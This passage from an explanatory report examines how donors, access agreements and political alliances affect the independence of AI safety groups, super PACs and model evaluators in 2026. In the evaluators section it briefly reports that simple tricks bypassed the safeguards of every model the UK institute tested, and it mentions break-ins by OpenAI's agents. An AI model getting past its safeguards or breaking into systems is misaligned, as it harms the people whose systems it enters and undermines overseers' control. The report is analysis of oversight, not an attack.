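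| Access to companies' models | Evaluators on developers | Early access, data, permission to publish | Bad results appear late, without names or not at all |
| Alliance with a party or administration | Advocates on politicians | Meetings, appointments, contracts | A group excuses in its allies what it condemns in their opponents |

A group's dependence on a donor is hard to detect while the two agree, because a group that shares its donor's opinions behaves much like one that is afraid of losing the donation. An outsider can tell the difference only when the donor does something the group has reason to criticise.

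### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates if it works independently of their campaigns. In 2026, people who made their money in AI funded two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override stricter state laws. Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wants stricter rules. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

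Public First and Leading the Future both claimed success in November. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled at the time.

The $63 million is Public First's own figure, and its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show much less. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles those filings, puts the Democratic arm's spending on candidates at $18.49 million by December 1. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts the Republican arm's at $7.88 million, and the network's third committee reported no such spending. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* added up the other side's filings in late November.

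| Network | Spending reported in the press | Spending on candidates in FEC filings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | $26.4 million | About $37 million |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | $37.3 million | About $17 million |

Some of the difference is money that the FEC totals leave out. Public First gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Florida's race for governor, which is a state election. Each network also includes a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors. Outsiders can't check how much of the remaining difference went to those ads.

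Even the filings have gaps. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, has complained to the FEC that each of Leading the Future's two party arms paid almost all its money to a single newly formed company. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* argues that this hides how the committees spent the money. If the complaint is right, the public can see which candidate the money was meant to help but not who finally received it.

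### What a win rate leaves out

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. These rates are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing people who would win anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 30% chance. The group could still have expected about 41 of them, or 85%, to win if it had done nothing.

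The actual pattern was close to this. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure was about $5 million for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

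A donor may still have good reason to support a safe candidate, even though the money won't change the result, because the winner will have a vote for years and may take the donor's calls. But winners don't always do what their donors hoped. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future helped in his campaign for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

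Voters often could not tell that the advertisements they saw had anything to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one that praised McAdams for fighting "MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran advertisements for and against Trump, depending on the audience. None of these examples mentioned AI. A candidate who wins this way has no mandate from voters on AI, and a safety group that campaigns on other subjects can less credibly claim to be informing the public.

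Influence also includes stopping laws from passing. A bill needs the House, the Senate and usually the president's signature, so a network that wants fewer rules can block it at any one stage, while a network that wants more has to win at every stage. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The best measure of either network's influence would be the bills that legislators weakened or never introduced because they feared an attack, but those aren't recorded in any filing.

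### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, had written the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he was far behind the leading candidates at the time, and the attack helped his campaign.

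Public First then spent $15.03 million supporting him, 57% of its committees' reported spending on candidates. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million opposing him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. He lost in June. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher led him 39.1% to 35% (HR NEWS, 2026).

A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million to help Lasher, Bores's main rival, and the winning side appears to have had less money only if that spending is left out. With it, the money against Bores and for Lasher came to about $18 million. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman. One race isn't enough to tell whether the attack lost Bores the four points he needed or gave an obscure candidate the fame that brought him so close.

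The effects outside Manhattan are easier to see. OpenAI's employees objected strongly to Leading the Future's part in the race, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Both networks spent little on contested races afterwards. A few days after the vote, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money. But Leading the Future had shown that it would spend $8 million against a single state legislator, which could make legislators elsewhere wary of opposing it.

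A primary in Oregon four years earlier had gone much the same way. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed, funded a super PAC that spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a newcomer who wanted to prevent pandemics. His rivals made the billionaire's money an issue, and Flynn lost by a wide margin.

### Depending on one donor

Leading the Future depends on very few people. By the end of March 2026 its main committee had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that four people had given more than 99% of it: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife Anna. When Brockman changed his mind about the next $25 million, the network lost the equivalent of a third of what it had raised by March. His own staff had pressed him, though they had no formal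 say in how the network spent its money.

Public First depends heavily on Anthropic. Its nonprofit arm said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Three weeks later Anthropic announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. The company has supplied between about two-fifths and half of the money, depending on whether the June figure included the second gift. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs. He and five other Anthropic employees gave almost two-thirds of the money that super PAC has received.

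Anthropic (2026) says that Public First cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because money for public education lets the group spend other donors' money on elections. The restriction was also not widely known at first, and people generally expected the first $20 million to pay for political advertisements, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. A candidate who believed this may have thought that Public First had more to spend on elections than it did.

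Anthropic's draft federal bill tests whether Public First is independent of Anthropic, its main donor. HR NEWS reports that the group opposes overriding state laws, and the draft would have overridden some of them. If the group were independent, it would criticise the draft as sharply as it would a similar one from OpenAI. Silence would be a warning sign, although the group might have objected in private.

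The problem predates the midterms. Open Philanthropy helped start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with a grant in 2019 and gave it another $42 million in 2021. The two grants made up nearly all of the centre's funding. RAND received about $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, but it takes in more than $300 million a year and could carry on without such grants. CSET says it has complete discretion over its research, but a centre so dependent on one funder can hardly ignore what that funder wants. The limits that Good Ventures set on conservative AI policy work show that a large donor can shape a field without giving orders.

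### Staff paid by outsiders

Open Philanthropy also helped to put people inside government. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service paid more than a dozen fellows to work on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for developers of advanced AI.

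Paying such salaries is legal, and other organisations do it, but critics objected to the funder's interests. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that licences would entrench a few leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

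Open Philanthropy replied that it did not choose or place the fellows, and that licences would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to charity. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in a document updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

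The claim that the fellows were there to make Anthropic richer is weak, because Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had opposed licences that June, saying they looked like "picking winners". The complaint about openness is stronger. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, said he had shared a detailed licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the next recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not final, but people who disagreed with it could not respond to it without seeing it.

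Some of the ties loosened afterwards. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, left the trust that helps govern Anthropic in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and the Open Philanthropy officer left Anthropic's board in 2024. Another tie grew stronger when Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Horizon continued its fellowships, and after the 2024 election Open Philanthropy's staff said Horizon fellows regularly worked with Republicans.

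Congress has never passed a licensing law for advanced AI, the outcome that critics feared most. When Heinrich, Rounds, Young and the Senate's majority leader published their plan for AI in May 2024, they called for $32 billion a year for research and did not propose licences. If the fellows were meant to deliver a licensing law, funding them was a poor investment, although a bill can fail for many reasons.

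Offices accept outside fellows mainly because they lack their own experts. Remco Zwetsloot, a founder of Horizon, told Politico that government offices need permanent specialists, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. Public money for those jobs would solve the problem more fully than any disclosure rule. Until Congress provides it, an office that refuses fellows may rely more on lobbyists.

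### Evaluators who need permission

An organisation that tests AI models needs access to them, and only the developer can give access to a closed model. The three best-known evaluators have different sources of funding, but all depend on developers for this access.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access to closed models | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Charitable donors | The developer, by agreement | METR, within the terms of each agreement |
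| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The developer, voluntarily | The institute, which belongs to a government department |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department |

METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free use of their models and computing credits. A developer that dislikes a report therefore can't cut METR's income, but it can deny METR early access to its next model or set conditions. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text, and said it had published no other report under that condition. By disclosing the condition, METR let readers judge how far to trust the report.

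The British institute has published unwelcome results from the beginning, but it has sometimes withheld names. In May 2024 it reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of every model it had tested for this, but it did not say which companies had made the models. A customer or legislator could learn that the whole industry had a problem but not which developer to avoid. The institute did name GLM-5.2 in its July 2026 study of cyberattacks, but that model is open, so the institute needed no developer's permission and could not lose access as punishment.

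METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's systems and published the weaknesses they found. This is the clearest evidence that evaluators with access to a company's systems can still criticise it publicly. However, the circumstances were favourable, because after its agents' break-ins OpenAI had more to gain from outside scrutiny than from secrecy. It would be a harder test of a company's tolerance for criticism if, a week before a profitable release, an evaluator found a serious fault that nobody else knew about.

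Public funding protects an evaluator from pressure by donors and developers but exposes it to pressure from ministers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later, the Trump administration similarly turned the US AI Safety Institute, founded under President Biden, into CAISI. Both institutes continued to test for dangerous abilities. But CAISI's prominent reports in 2026 included harsh comparisons of Chinese models with American ones, which suited the administration. CAISI would give much better evidence of its independence by publishing an equally detailed and unflattering report on an American model from a company that the White House favours.

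Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Embedded evaluators could see training runs and internal tests as they happen, instead of relying on what a company chose to send them. They would also work in the same offices as the people they were judging, and might become friends with them.

American bank supervision shows how examiners placed inside a company can lose their independence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a public regulator, places examiners inside large banks. One of them, Carmen Segarra, concluded in 2012 that Goldman Sachs had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She says the regulator fired her for refusing to change that finding, but the regulator denies this. Her secret recordings, published in 2014, showed that her colleagues were very cautious about challenging the bank. These examiners had legal authority,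 which evaluators at an AI company would not have under a voluntary promise.

Inspectors at American nuclear plants are more independent. The plants' owners pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but the commission employs the inspectors, and owners cannot choose or dismiss them. The source of the money therefore matters less than whether the company can decide who receives it. To be independent, evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would need contracts that the company cannot end after a bad report, and the right to warn a regulator or the public without the company's approval. An evaluator who leaves early and is not allowed to explain why would be a clear sign that the arrangement had failed.

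### Friends in office

Advocates who work closely with one administration can lose what they gained when the next one takes office. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He replaced it with a voluntary review almost a year and a half later.

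An administration can also punish companies that disagree with it, as Anthropic found when it kept its two limits on military use and lost the Pentagon's business. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence of independence. The company has since tried to improve its relations with the government. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) describes Tom Brown, one of its founders, as Amodei's link to the White House and a new donor to Republican causes. If the company became slower to criticise the administration's AI policy as those ties grew, it would have lost some independence.

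OpenAI's leadership has favored one party more heavily. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the Brockmans gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the technology industry, then won both chambers of Congress. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas.

Public First tried harder to be bipartisan than its spending on Bores suggests. Outside his race, its Republican arm spent $7.9 million and its Democratic arm about $3.5 million. But several of the Republicans it backed lost, and UA.News reports that it did better with Democrats. Carson, its Democratic leader, celebrated the results as a crushing blow to opponents of regulation.

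The danger for people who worry about existential risk is that AI safety becomes a Democratic cause. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so a safety bill needs at least four Republican votes to reach 60, and the signature of a president who has rejected most guardrails. A Republican senator who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will find it harder to vote for a bill that her party's donors and voters see as an attack on them. The partisan split would also make it easier for the next Republican majority to repeal any law that did pass.

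The parties are not yet fully split on AI regulation. Weigel describes Republican politicians who opposed a ban on state AI laws because they worried about children, jobs and states' rights. Their reasons have little to do with extinction, but they make possible an alliance that a purely Democratic campaign would rule out.

### Staying outside or taking part

People who want safety groups to stay out of politics can point to the midterms. The two AI networks spent more than $60 million on candidates by the official count, and politicians learned that AI money could embarrass them. Bores told Politico that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry is "just kryptonite for a campaign". His own campaign had relied on $15 million from a network partly funded by Anthropic, and a suspicious voter might see that as the same kind of alliance.

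Campaigners with far less money had clearer victories. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told the outlet that members of Congress will fear angry voters more than the industry's spending. Campaigners who need nothing from a developer or a senator can also make demands that insiders find awkward, such as a halt to frontier training. However, most of the city votes were about electricity, water and noise. Public anger can make politicians act on AI, but they cannot learn from it what an auditor should look for in a model.

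The strongest reason to take part in politics is that others will write the rules if safety advocates don't. Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million by the end of 2025, before Anthropic made its first gift to Public First. Without a rival network, a legislator who proposed a safety law could not have expected help against that money. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, will both enter Congress with Public First's support. Staff at Open Philanthropy have also argued that most practical progress, including chip export controls and the EU's code of practice, came from a few dozen people who worked for years out of public view.

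Those gains are real, but it is hard to say how many required the methods that most reduce independence. Wiener wrote SB 53 and Bores wrote the RAISE Act before either network had spent money on a candidate. Expert advice and published tests did more for the laws now in force than campaign advertisements, and they usually require less secrecy. Election money may matter more for the next laws, because legislators now know that someone will pay to defeat them.

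Some groups can advise officials or test models while others criticise from outside, but this works only if the critics don't need the same donors. A campaign group that is independent of Congress may still hesitate to say that congressional fellows are doing harm if it relies on the foundation that pays for them. Large gifts without conditions avoid this problem. Buterin's gift left the Future of Life Institute free to adopt methods he rejects.
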